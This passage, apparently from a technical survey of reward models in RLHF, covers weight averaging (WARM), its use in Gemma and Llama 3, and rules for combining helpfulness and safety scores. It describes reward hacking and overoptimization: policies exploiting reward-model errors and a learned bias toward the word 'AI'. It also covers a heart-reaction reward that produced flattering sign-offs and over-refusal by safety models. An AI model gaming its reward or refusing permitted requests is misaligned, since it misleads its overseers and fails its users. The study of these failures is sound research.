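This gap is a product of two differences, so it is tiny when the models are similar. If the weights and the strengths each differ by 0.1, the scores differ by only 0.0025. Weight averaging therefore approximates an ensemble's mean score with little compute. Consistent with this, the two methods had closely matching accuracies in experiments on summaries from other policies.

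The two methods give different scores when only one model has learned a feature. If w and f are both 1 in the first model and both 0 in the second, the ensemble's mean score is 0.5. The averaged model has a weight and a strength of 0.5 each, so its score is 0.25. Ramé and colleagues extend this to many runs. If a fraction p of the runs learn a feature, an ensemble counts it with weight p and an averaged model with weight p². Weight averaging therefore lowers the weight of a feature that 90% of runs learn from 0.9 to 0.81, and that of a feature that 20% learn from 0.2 to 0.04.

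The derivation assumes that the features are unrelated, that each run either learns a feature completely or ignores it, and that the number of runs is unlimited. Real networks satisfy none of these assumptions exactly. The result still suggests why averaging could help. A pattern that nearly every run learns is more likely to hold in new responses than one that a few runs learned from particular training examples.

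### The corrupted-label test

To test this explanation, Ramé and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected summaries in 25% of the training comparisons. They then compared a model made by averaging two reward models' weights with an ensemble that averaged the same two models' scores.

The ensemble reproduced more of the swapped labels than the averaged model did, so it had memorized more of the errors. It was also slightly more accurate on the training comparisons with correct labels. The averaged model was as good or better on held-out comparisons of the same kind, and clearly better on summaries from other policies. This pattern fits the theory that averaging the weights suppresses features that few runs share, since each run memorizes a somewhat different set of wrong labels.

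The averaged model still memorized many of the swapped labels. In the main example it reproduced roughly 45% of them. A reward model that ignored them would have reproduced only about 23%, since these models are right on about 77% of held-out comparisons. The test is also limited in the same way as the one by Coste and colleagues, because the wrong labels were random, unlike the consistent mistakes that people make.

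### Results with optimized policies

Ramé and colleagues used a larger PaLM model, rather than people, to judge the resulting summaries. They call this model a preference oracle and prompted it to reason before choosing. It compared each pair of summaries in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second position. They had used the same procedure to label the reward models' training data. The win rates therefore measure how often each policy's summaries were preferred by the AI labeler that its reward model was trained to imitate. Earlier research had found that this type of labeling performs similarly to human labeling, but these experiments don't test that. Ramé and colleagues also tracked quality with a control reward model, which was larger than the ones under test and pretrained separately.

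In best-of-n sampling with up to 1,000 summaries per post, the oracle preferred summaries chosen by a weight average of six reward models to randomly chosen ones up to 92.5% of the time. More often than not, it also preferred them to summaries chosen by single reward models, a two-model average or a two-model ensemble.

Best-of-n sampling is a fairly mild test because it stays close to the starting distribution. The KL divergence from that distribution is approximately log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only 5.9 for n = 1,000, whereas it reached the hundreds in the reinforcement learning experiments. In those experiments, the control score rose and then collapsed, the usual sign of overoptimization. Averaging the weights raised the peak and delayed the collapse.

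After 3,500 training steps, the policy trained with M = 6 beat the starting policy 99.8% of the time. In the paper's headline result, it also won 79.4% of the time against a policy trained for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model. Raising M to 10 delayed the collapse further but did not improve peak quality. The experimenters suspect this is because the four added models were less accurate.

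Delaying the collapse is useful even without a higher peak, because a developer cannot tell from the reward model's own score when to stop, and a later collapse leaves more room for error. The averaged model worked best with a weaker KL penalty than the single model did, because the policy could move further from its starting point before quality fell.

The comparison with ensembles is less convincing. Because of the computation required, the experimenters tested ensembles of only two models and always used the mean of their scores. In reinforcement learning, a weight average of two models did better than an ensemble of two. No experiment compares a weight average of six models with an ensemble of six, or with an ensemble that penalizes disagreement.

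Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide some outside evidence in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, where they test their own method, which penalizes a change inside the policy that tends to accompany reward hacking. For comparison, they trained policies based on Llama 3 8B with several kinds of reward, including an average of six reward models and ensembles of five. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 judged the new method the outright winner, so a lower number means a stronger competitor.

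| Reward for the competing policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 76 | 78 | 68 | 66 |
| Ensemble, mean | 64 | 66 | 57 | 52 |
| Ensemble, minimum | 48 | 63 | 45 | 56 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 59 | 64 | 49 | 40 |
| Averaged weights | 56 | 57 | 53 | 43 |

Miao and colleagues compared each policy with their own method but not with the other competitors, so comparisons among the competitors are indirect. Measured this way, the averaged model did better than the single reward model and the ensemble mean on all four tests. Results against the two more cautious ensemble rules were mixed. The minimum did better than the averaged model on helpfulness and on AlpacaFarm, a general set of instructions, while the variance penalty did better on AlpacaFarm and summaries. These results suggest that weight averaging is useful outside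 Google's setup, and that an ensemble's disagreement is still useful too.

### Errors that survive averaging

Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that averaging does not remove every bias in the preference data. They expect that if every reward model relies mainly on the length of a summary, the averaged model will too.

Their own theory implies that averaging the weights could make the problem relatively worse, because the squaring that suppresses memorized errors also suppresses useful features that only some runs learn. Suppose all runs learn to reward length, while 60% learn to reward some subtler sign of quality. An ensemble weights the two features 1 to 0.6, while an averaged model weights them 1 to 0.36, which gives length more relative influence.

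Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested WARM on preference data with a shared bias of this kind. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either better answers that included the word "AI" or worse answers that did not. GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. Only the preferred answer contained "AI" in 41% of the pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%.

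When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But a reward model trained on the comparisons preferred the one with "AI" 77% of the time, because it could not separate the word from quality using that data. Reinforcement learning with this ordinary reward model raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to 100%.

WARM did not prevent this. Its averaged model also rewarded the biased answers, and the policy trained with it reached 100% sooner than those trained with the two other robust reward models in the comparison. Hahm and colleagues built the policy to produce the correlation, so the experiment does not show how often such biases arise in practice. It does show the effect of a bias that is already in the data. Averaging cannot remove such a bias because every run is trained on it.

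### What happens to the disagreement

Suppose three reward models give one response the scores 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, and another the scores 4.0, 2.0 and 0.0. If the models are similar enough for the first approximation to hold, the averaged model gives both responses a score of about 2.0. A trainer who has only this model can't tell from the score that the original models disagreed about the second response, and so can't single it out for a lower reward, human labeling or a stronger judge.

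In the simplified theory, averaging implicitly discounts features on which the runs disagree, much as a variance penalty would. The weight p² equals p − p(1 − p), and p(1 − p) is the variance across runs in whether they learn the feature. But a developer cannot adjust the strength of this discount, because it follows directly from the averaging. The discount also shrinks a feature's effect toward zero whether the feature raises or lowers the score. If the feature counts against a response, the discount raises the score, whereas a variance penalty always lowers it.

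WARM therefore reduces error without estimating uncertainty. Ramé and colleagues list this as a limitation, but note that in experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, the plain mean often did about as well as rules that use disagreement. The lack of an uncertainty estimate may therefore matter little for the reward itself. It matters more for deciding which responses people should label, or for noticing that a policy has started producing responses that the reward model can't judge reliably.

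A developer could recover some of the information by keeping the original models and running them on a small sample of the policy's responses. This would take far less compute than scoring every response with an ensemble. Ramé and colleagues do not test this.

### Reward modeling in Gemma

Gemma is Google DeepMind's family of open models, which anyone can download. The reports on its four generations let readers follow the method from a research paper into a released model.

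*Gemma* (2024) describes how the developers of the first-generation models collected pairs of responses ranked by people and trained a Bradley–Terry reward model, "similarly to Gemini". To adjust the training settings and limit reward hacking, they had a more capable model compare the policy's answers with a baseline model's. A separate judge like this can detect overoptimization that the reward model's own score does not show. The paper does not mention averaging reward models or using an ensemble.

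The second generation had a new reward model, about ten times the size of the policy and more focused on conversations with several turns. *Gemma 2* (2024) also describes averaging models from training runs with different settings. For this it cites WARP, a method related to WARM that averages policies instead of reward models. The paper does not say that reward models were averaged.

The size of the new reward model helps explain why averaging might appeal to Google. If the ten-to-one ratio held for the largest Gemma 2 policy, which has 27 billion parameters, an ensemble of five reward models would take about 2.7 terabytes, compared with 540 gigabytes for one averaged model.

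*Gemma 3 Technical Report* (March 2025), published 14 months after the WARM paper, clearly states that the models' reinforcement learning used improved versions of WARM, WARP and BOND. BOND trains a policy to imitate best-of-n sampling. The rewards included the results of running code, known answers to math problems, and weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback. This is stated use, the best grade of evidence, and it covers a family of models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

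The Gemma 3 report doesn't show how much the averaging helped. Human raters in an online comparison gave the 27-billion-parameter model a preliminary rating of 1338, compared with 1220 for its predecessor, which corresponds to winning about two thirds of the time. But Google had also changed the architecture, the training data, the teacher model and several of the other rewards. The report includes separate experiments on architecture and the size of the teacher model, but none on the reward model. It also doesn't explain how Google's version of WARM improves on the published one.

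*Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026) does not repeat the statement. It describes only "a similar post-training approach as in Gemma 3", with the addition of a mode in which the model reasons before answering. It does not mention reward models or weight averaging, or cite the WARM paper. The "similar" approach could well include averaged reward models, especially since six of the seven people who wrote the WARM paper are core contributors to Gemma 4. It could also be one in which checked answers to math and coding problems had taken over much of the reward model's role. The evidence for Gemma 4 is an indirect reference to an earlier statement, so it is weaker than the evidence for Gemma 3.

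### Reward-model averaging in Llama 3

Meta also reports averaging reward models, at a much larger scale. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) states that Meta averaged models from experiments with different data or settings at each stage of post-training, explicitly including the reward-model stage. The description covers the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. The paper cites earlier research on weight averaging instead of the WARM paper. Meta's version also differs from WARM in combining models trained on different versions of the data, which Ramé and colleagues had suggested as an extension but had not tested.

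Llama 3's reward model had a more limited role than Gemma 3's. Meta used it to select training examples, not to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. The latest model usually generated between 10 and 30 responses to each prompt, and Meta trained the next model on the response that the reward model scored highest. Meta then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It repeated this process six times with new human comparisons.

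This arrangement gives the policy much less opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors. Choosing the best of 30 responses produces a KL divergence of only about 2.4, far below the range in which quality collapsed in the WARM experiments. The divergence could grow over six rounds, but Meta could use new comparisons from each round to correct the reward model. Llama 3 is good evidence that a leading developer averaged its reward models, but not that averaging prevents overoptimization under heavy reinforcement learning.

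Meta also rated the quality of candidate training examples with both the reward model and a prompted version of Llama 3. The two often disagreed, but the developers did not treat this as a reason for caution. They kept an example if either model rated it highly, because this rule found the most good examples in an internal test.

Neither company reports the accuracy of the models before and after averaging, the value of M, or a comparison with a policy trained on a single reward model. Neither mentions measuring disagreement among the models before combining them. Without M, readers can't tell whether the production versions resemble the average of two models, which gave modest gains in the WARM experiments, or the average of six, which produced the 79.4% win rate.

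## Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety

Several developers have trained one reward model to score helpfulness and another to score safety, with a rule that turns the two scores into one reward. Separate scores are useful when the two goals conflict. Clear instructions for making a bomb, for example, are helpful to the person who asked for them but dangerous to other people. The two models measure different things, unlike the members of a prediction ensemble. Developers have reported using this design for Llama 2, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, so there is much better evidence of its use in released models than for ensembles. It is less clear whether the design accounts for uncertainty.

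### Llama 2's two reward models

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the paper on Meta's second generation of open models, gives the fullest account. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in which annotators wrote a prompt and chose between two answers. Some annotators followed helpfulness guidelines. Others followed safety guidelines, wrote prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, and recorded whether each answer was safe. Meta left out comparisons in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. In the remaining safety comparisons, only the preferred answer was safe in 18% of cases, both answers were safe in 47%, and both were unsafe in 35%.

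Meta trained both reward models on a mix of helpfulness and safety data. It trained the helpfulness model on all of its helpfulness comparisons, plus equal parts of safety comparisons and public preference data. The safety model's training data was 90% safety comparisons, drawn from Meta's own data and a public harmlessness dataset from Anthropic, and 10% helpfulness data. The helpfulness data was especially useful for comparing two safe answers.

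The table gives the percentage of held-out comparisons in which each model agreed with the annotator, with separate figures for those in which the annotator called one answer "significantly better".

| Comparisons | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, all | 64.5 | 62.8 |
| Safety, significantly better | 94.3 | 89.9 |
| Helpfulness, all | 56.2 | 63.2 |
| Helpfulness, significantly better | 64.6 | 80.7 |

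The helpfulness reward model outscored the safety reward model by seven points on helpfulness comparisons and trailed it by only 1.7 points on safety comparisons.

The gap is small partly because of what the safety test contains. The safety model was right 94.3% of the time when one answer was safe and the other wasn't, but only 56.9% of the time when both were safe and 59.9% when both were unsafe. Weighting these figures by each category's share of Meta's data gives 64.7%, almost exactly the reported average. Most of the test therefore compares two answers that are both safe or both unsafe, and neither model is good at ranking those. Where annotators had a strong preference, the safety model was wrong in 5.7% of comparisons and the helpfulness model in 10.1%, a more substantial difference.

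Touvron and colleagues argue that one model would struggle to judge both helpfulness and safety, because it would have to recognize adversarial prompts as well as compare answers. The accuracy figures fit this argument but don't test it, because they cover only the two specialized models and not a single model trained evenly on all the data.

### Llama 2's combination rule

Both models give scores between 0 and 1. Meta tagged the prompts that seemed likely to draw unsafe answers and used only the safety score for those. For all other prompts, it used the safety score if that was below 0.15 and the helpfulness score otherwise. Meta converted the chosen score p to its logit, log(p/(1 − p)), and rescaled the result before subtracting a KL penalty.

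Suppose an answer to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.95. If its safety score is 0.14, the rule uses the safety score and the logit is −1.82. If its safety score is 0.16, the rule uses the helpfulness score instead and the logit is +2.94. Raising the safety score by 0.02 therefore raises the reward by almost five points, but raising it further, even to 0.99, changes nothing. This gives the policy a strong incentive to cross the threshold but no incentive to make the answer any safer.

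Under this rule, failing the safety check can raise an unhelpful answer's reward. An answer with a helpfulness score of 0.10 gets a reward of −1.82 if its safety score is 0.14, which fails the check, but −2.20 if its safety score is 0.16, which passes. This happens whenever the helpfulness score is lower than the failing safety score. It probably matters little in practice, because training favors answers with high helpfulness scores anyway, but giving every failing answer the minimum reward would avoid it.

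Meta measured the threshold on its safety test set and found a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55. Of every 100 unsafe answers, the threshold catches 55, and it flags about seven safe answers along with them. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe answer that the threshold misses receives a reward for helpfulness alone, which may be high because the answer complies with a harmful request. The policy then learns to produce more answers like it, so the share of unsafe answers missed could grow during training.

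A higher threshold would have caught more unsafe answers. At 0.5, the safety model caught 90.4% of them, up from 73.0% before Meta added a term to its training loss that taught it to separate safe answers from unsafe ones. Meta chose the lower threshold, presumably to avoid penalizing good answers to ordinary questions. That risk is more serious than a precision of 0.89 suggests. About 44% of the answers in Meta's safety data were unsafe, and at that rate the reported figures imply that the lower threshold flags about 5% of safe answers. If only 1% of the answers to untagged prompts were unsafe and the threshold still flagged 5% of safe ones, about nine in ten flagged answers would be safe. The true share is likely lower, since ordinary answers should be easier to recognize as safe than answers to adversarial prompts.

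### Earlier and later versions

DeepMind used separate reward models before Meta did. Its 2022 research chatbot, Sparrow, had one for people's preferences and another that estimated whether an answer broke one of a list of written rules. For GPT-4, released in March 2023, OpenAI added "rule-based reward models". These were prompted copies of GPT-4 that used a written rubric to classify an answer, for instance as a refusal in the desired style or as disallowed content. The classification supplied an extra reward during RLHF.

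It isn't clear whether Meta kept separate reward models for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, in its general account of post-training, describes a single reward model "covering different capabilities" and gives no rule for combining scores. Meta also released a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, but as a filter for deployed systems. When applied to both prompts and answers in English, it cut violations by 86% and roughly doubled the rate of needless refusals.

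In a later Meta paper, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy with separate helpfulness and safety reward models. This is good evidence that Meta was still using the two-model design in experiments on live users in 2025. The paper is weak evidence about Llama 3 itself. It compares the training data for its helpfulness model with that of the "primary Llama3 reward model", and "primary" may imply that there were others.

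Those experiments added a third reward model, which predicted whether a user would react to an answer with a heart emoji. Each model scored answers to its own set of prompts. The helpfulness model had a weight of 0.7, the safety model 0.3, and the heart model 0, 0.1 or 0.3. With the heart model at 0.3, heart reactions from live users rose by 28%, but the policy's helpfulness and safety scores fell, and it began ending conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The heart model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because users rarely react to refusals with a heart. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety model to offset this bias. A second reward model can evidently compensate for a bias in the first if the developer knows the direction of the bias.

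*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes a simpler arrangement. The developers trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times with the order shuffled, and the developers kept only pairs with a clear average difference. They also balanced the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. They trained the safety model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labeled "safe" or "unsafe". It learned to classify answers individually, which avoids the comparisons between equally safe answers on which Llama 2's safety model did poorly.

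DeepSeek assigned each general prompt to either the helpfulness dataset or the safety dataset, and the answer received only that dataset's reward. A harmful answer to a prompt in the helpfulness dataset therefore got no safety check, not even a threshold like Llama 2's. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, while the safety model also scored the reasoning before it, where harmful content can appear even if the final answer is harmless.

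### Multiplying the scores for GPT-5

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes another rule, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. One reward model gives an answer a helpfulness score h, another gives it a safety score s, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is h × s. The safety score is 0 for severe violations, 1 for compliant answers, and somewhere in between for mild violations. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by declining clearly and offering a useful alternative.

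The rules can rank the same answers differently. In the table, answer A is helpful but unsafe, B is helpful but borderline, and C is a safe refusal with some useful suggestions.

| Rule | A (h = 0.95, s = 0.05) | B (h = 0.90, s = 0.50) | C (h = 0.40, s = 0.98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2, untagged prompt | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2, tagged prompt | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
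| Product | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

The weighted sum scores the unsafe answer above the refusal, because enough helpfulness can offset any amount of harm. The other rules prevent this. The product also removes the jump at Llama 2's threshold, so every improvement in safety raises the reward. But it still scores the borderline answer above the safe refusal, as Llama 2's rule does when the prompt has no tag.

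OpenAI wanted to stop its models from judging a request by its wording. Its earlier model o3 gave full instructions for igniting a firework composition at a distance when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the same question sounded more sinister. GPT-5 declined to give the specifications and pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data.

Yuan and colleagues compared the old and new training on two otherwise identical models, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and four answers to each. The new method made answers safer on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, kept safety about the same on openly malicious prompts, and raised helpfulness. These results are good evidence for the method as a whole but weaker evidence for multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores, because the new model also learned from different example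 answers and had a third option between complying and refusing.

### Gates and strict priorities in MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (June 2026) describes a more elaborate reward for a reasoning model that has a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them at a time. Microsoft trained three specialists, one of them for helpfulness and safety, and then combined them into a single model. The reward for the helpfulness and safety specialist drew on one reward model trained on human preferences, which rates answers from 1 to 5, along with language-model judges and automatic checks.

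Safety judges assess each answer for compliance with Microsoft's policies, appropriate refusal, and tone. The refusal assessment penalizes needless refusals as well as harmful compliance. A reward that penalized only harm would favor a model that refuses everything. The training prompts also include sensitive questions that the model should answer.

Microsoft says it doesn't simply add the scores because they have different scales, so whichever varies most would dominate, and because high scores elsewhere should not make up for failing some requirements. For safety it uses a gated reward. If the judge finds that an answer violates policy, the answer receives the minimum reward whatever its other scores. Otherwise, the reward is a weighted mixture of the scores. Unlike Llama 2's rule, this one can never raise an answer's reward because the answer violated policy.

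An internal audit supports the gate. The preference model gave a score of 3 or more to 87.8% of the responses that violated policy, and expected safety ratings on the same kind of scale correlated only weakly with the compliance verdict (0.293, where 1 is perfect agreement). A policy trained on the preference model alone would therefore have received fairly high rewards for many violations. Microsoft does not give the size of the audit or the share of compliant responses that scored 3 or more, so readers can't tell how much lower the preference model scored violations than compliant responses. The compliance verdicts also seem to come from the safety judge, so some of the 87.8% may be compliant responses that the judge wrongly failed. Under a gate, such responses get no reward for their quality.

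For other prompts, including tests of instruction following, Microsoft ranks the rewards in strict order of priority, a method it calls lexicographic shaping. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the second most important criterion is used to compare them only if every answer in the group has the same score on the most important one.

The lower criterion matters far less often in larger groups. If each answer independently has a 95% chance of following the instructions, all 16 answers in a group will do so 44% of the time. With 128 answers, the number Microsoft typically draws after a trial round of 16, this happens about 0.1% of the time. The model therefore learns almost nothing about writing quality from such prompts until it follows the instructions nearly every time.

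Strict priority also treats the top-priority score as exact. If three answers score 1.0 for following instructions and a fourth, much better written, scores 0.9 only because a judge misread one requirement, the fourth loses because of that misreading. Microsoft averages several passes of the judge, which reduces such errors but makes exact ties rarer. A method that accounted for the judge's uncertainty would treat scores within the judge's margin of error as tied and choose between those answers on quality.

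Microsoft used a similar recipe in a short final round of training on the combined model, so these rules shaped the model it released. MAI-Thinking-1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 88 on AIR-Bench, a public safety test, so the whole process produced a competitive model. But Microsoft doesn't report training a policy without the rules for comparison, so it's unclear how much the gate contributed.

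One of its other rewards concerns the policy's uncertainty. On factual questions, a confident correct answer gets the highest reward, a hesitant correct answer gets less, declining to answer is neutral, and a confident error is penalized the most. This teaches the policy to express doubt about its knowledge, but the reward does not account for the possibility that the judge assigning it might be wrong.

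### Whether the two objectives need separate models

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) tested the assumption behind the split more directly than Meta had. They trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's public preference data. A third used only the helpfulness comparisons, a third only the harmlessness comparisons, and a third both. Training on both made the models much worse at preferring refusals to dangerous requests. On one set of such requests, the harmlessness models preferred the refusal 95.8% of the time and the mixed models only 41.6%.

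XSTest includes some prompts that are harmful and others that only sound harmful. The table gives the percentage of correct preferences on each type.

| Training data | Should refuse | Should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7 | 5.8 |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5 | 91.4 |
| Both | 86.1 | 63.9 |

The harmlessness models nearly always preferred a refusal, and the helpfulness models an answer. Averaged over the two columns, each type of specialist is right about half the time, while the mixed models are right 75% of the time. Specialists are therefore useful only if something else determines which one to use. Llama 2 used the prompt tags and the threshold for this, and DeepSeek-R1 sorted prompts into datasets. Choosing the wrong specialist could be worse than the interference that separate models are meant to avoid. Meta's specialists were less extreme than these, probably because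 each was trained on some of the other's data.

Tanwar and Atanasova also identified the 10% of neurons that were most active on each objective and found that about half were the same for both, compared with 30% by chance. Switching off these shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while switching off the unshared ones had little effect. When they copied the shared neurons' activity from a specialist into a mixed model, the two specialists tended to push its harmlessness judgments in opposite directions. This conflict was barely detectable on helpfulness tasks. The experiments used GPT-2 and SmolLM2 models, which are far smaller than the reward models behind Llama 2 or GPT-5, and a larger model may be able to represent the two objectives separately.

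Sharing one network can also help. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, combined an ordinary preference model with one that rates attributes such as correctness and verbosity. They optimized a 2-billion-parameter policy on prompts unlike those in the reward models' training data. When they averaged the scores of two separate models, quality, as measured by a larger reward model, rose steadily during reinforcement learning. But in best-of-n sampling, the pair did worse than an ordinary preference model alone, because the attribute model had much less training data and its errors made the average less reliable. Training both scorers on one network worked better in both tests, and the preference score alone then did about as well as the average of the two.

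The two studies are compatible. Zhang, Liu and colleagues' theoretical analysis assumes that attribute ratings and overall preference tend to rise together, which is reasonable for correctness and general quality. But helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, so learning about one can make a network worse at judging the other. Separate models make more sense for conflicting objectives, provided that neither model is too weak to rely on.

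### Making low scores count for more

A developer can keep adding the scores and still stop a high one from making up for a very low one. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow a concave curve from economics, in which each extra unit is worth less than the one before. In the version they found best, a harmlessness score r becomes

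log(1 + r) if r is above 0, and 2r if it is not.

Suppose one answer scores 3 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, while another scores 1 on both. Before the transformation, each answer's scores add up to 2. After it, the first answer totals 3 − 2 = 1 and the second totals 1 + 0.69 = 1.69, so training steers the policy toward the harmless answer.

The researchers, mostly at Google, trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model once with the plain sum and once with the transformed sum, and used a larger Gemma model to compare the results. Leaving out ties, the larger model judged the transformed version less harmful 75% of the time and more helpful 52% of the time. With ties counted as half a win, the harmlessness figure falls to 61%. Most of the benefit came from doubling the penalty on low scores. When the researchers removed that part and kept the logarithm, the model began dodging questions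 and its helpfulness dropped sharply. Removing the logarithm made only a modest difference. They did not compare the method with a gate or a product, the rules developers say they have used. The paper does not link the method to any released Gemma model.

### Whether any of this estimates uncertainty

None of these rules is uncertainty-aware in the strict sense. Each gives the same reward to any two answers with the same helpfulness and safety scores, even if one is unlike anything in the training data. A gap between the two scores isn't a sign of error, since bomb-making instructions should score high for helpfulness and low for safety.

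There is a reasonable case on the other side, which is that a threshold can be the right response to uncertainty when some errors cost more than others. Let p be the probability that an answer is safe, M the cost of passing an unsafe answer, and F the cost of blocking a safe one. Blocking is better on average when (1 − p)M is greater than pF, which means when

p < M/(M + F).

If passing an unsafe answer is nine times as bad as blocking a safe one, an answer should pass only if its probability of being safe is at least 0.9. An answer that is 80% likely to be safe then fails, because a 20% chance of passing an unsafe answer is worse than an 80% chance of blocking a safe one. A developer who sets a threshold this way is acting on uncertainty about whether the answer is safe.

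Llama 2's safety score may be close enough to a probability for this reading. If it were well calibrated, answers scoring below 0.15 would be unsafe more than 85% of the time, and Meta measured 89%. But the threshold looks lenient under the same formula, because 0.15 is optimal only if blocking a safe answer is almost six times as bad as passing an unsafe one. That may have been sensible for a backstop, since tagged prompts received the safety score regardless of the threshold. However, the threshold can't be defended as a cautious allowance for harm being worse than overblocking.

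In OpenAI's product rule, h × s, Yuan and colleagues define s as the degree to which an answer complies with policy, so a score of 0.5 means a mild violation, not an even chance of a serious one. The product would be the answer's expected value if s were instead the probability that the answer is safe, and unsafe answers were worth nothing.

Even a calibrated safety probability doesn't remove every source of error. Meta measured its threshold's precision and recall on a fixed test set, but the safety model may give confident, wrong scores to the new answers that reinforcement learning produces. None of these rules accounts for errors in the helpfulness score, which determines the reward for most answers once they pass the safety check.

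A developer could fill this gap by training several safety models. A gate could then close if any of them rated an answer unsafe, so disagreement about an unfamiliar answer would count against it. Applying the curve that Maura-Rivero and colleagues use to each model's score before averaging would also penalize uncertainty. Two harmlessness scores of 0 would still average to 0, while scores of −1 and 1 would average to −0.65. With a single safety model, the score would be 0 in both cases. Meta, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Microsoft do not describe any such step in their accounts of these models.

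## Uncertainty within a single reward model or judge

Developers can also get information about uncertainty from a single scorer. They can record in its training labels how sure the annotators were, design it to output a range of possible scores for each answer, or have it judge the same answer several times and check how much the verdicts vary. The reports on Llama 2, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and MAI-Thinking-1 each describe at least one of these methods. In most cases, however, the developers reduced the variation to a single number or label before training the policy, so an uncertain judgment counted as much as a confident one.

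### Labels that record the strength of a preference

Meta's annotators for Llama 2 rated how much better their chosen answer was on a four-point scale, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". Meta used the rating to add a margin, m, to the Bradley–Terry loss:

−log σ(r(x, y chosen) − r(x, y rejected) − m).

The margin m is larger for stronger preferences, and the gap between the two scores has to be larger by m to reach the same loss as without the margin. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example in which annotators rate each answer from 1 to 5 and the margin is the difference between the ratings. If the chosen answer is rated 5 and the rejected one 2, m is 3. A reward model that scores these answers 2 and 1 has a loss of 2.13, compared with 0.31 without the margin, so training pushes the scores apart much harder.

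The ratings also show where Llama 2's reward models disagreed with the annotators. The table gives the percentage of comparisons on which each model agreed.

| Annotator's rating | Safety model, safety comparisons | Helpfulness model, helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3 | 80.7 |
| Better | 76.3 | 67.5 |
| Slightly better | 65.7 | 60.9 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 55.3 | 54.7 |

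In the bottom row, both models did little better than chance. Annotators also agreed less often on similar answers. Much of the error there is therefore probably label noise that no reward model could remove.

Meta found that the margin improved the helpfulness model's accuracy, especially on pairs with a clear difference. But a margin is a weak way of allowing for doubtful labels, because an "unsure" label still trains the model to raise the chosen answer's score and lower the other's. The margin only strengthens the effect of confident labels, and not by much at first. When the two scores are equal, a margin of 3 roughly doubles the gradient on them. The trained model still outputs one score per answer, so the annotators' confidence is reflected only in the size of the gaps between scores.

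Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because of "diminishing improvements after data scaling" (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*). It also removed comparisons between similar responses from the training data. These comparisons are the most likely to have doubtful labels. The textbook notes that using preference strength has improved training in some cases but has not become standard practice.

### Softening an AI judge's labels

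*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant on harmlessness comparisons made by a language model instead of people. Anthropic gave this judge two answers with a multiple-choice question about which was less harmful, and used the probabilities it assigned to the two options as training targets. A judgment could therefore count as 70–30 instead of all or nothing. These soft labels worked much better than rounding the probabilities to 0 or 1, probably because the judge was fairly well calibrated.

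When Anthropic had the judge reason in writing before choosing, the judge usually named the better answer in its reasoning. The probability of that answer was then close to 1, however difficult the comparison. Anthropic therefore clamped the probabilities, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest value inside it. Clamping them to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and 40% to 60% helped more. Without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme responses. These were qualitative judgments about the policy's behavior, so they don't show how large the benefit was. Anthropic kept the 40–60% range for its main results and used it again in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) to make the two studies easier to compare.

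Clamping the target probability would make a policy less extreme because it limits how far any single comparison can push two answers' scores apart. A target of p pulls the gap between the scores toward log(p/(1 − p)), which is 4.6 for a target of 0.99, but only 1.4 for 0.8 and 0.4 for 0.6.

The clamp still makes only a general allowance for error. It changes judgments of 0.65 and 0.99 to the same value, 0.6, which removes any real difference in confidence between them. This lost little information here because the probabilities were already poorly calibrated. Anthropic notes that getting useful soft labels from a judge that reasons first would require sampling its reasoning several times for each comparison.

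### Reward models that output a distribution

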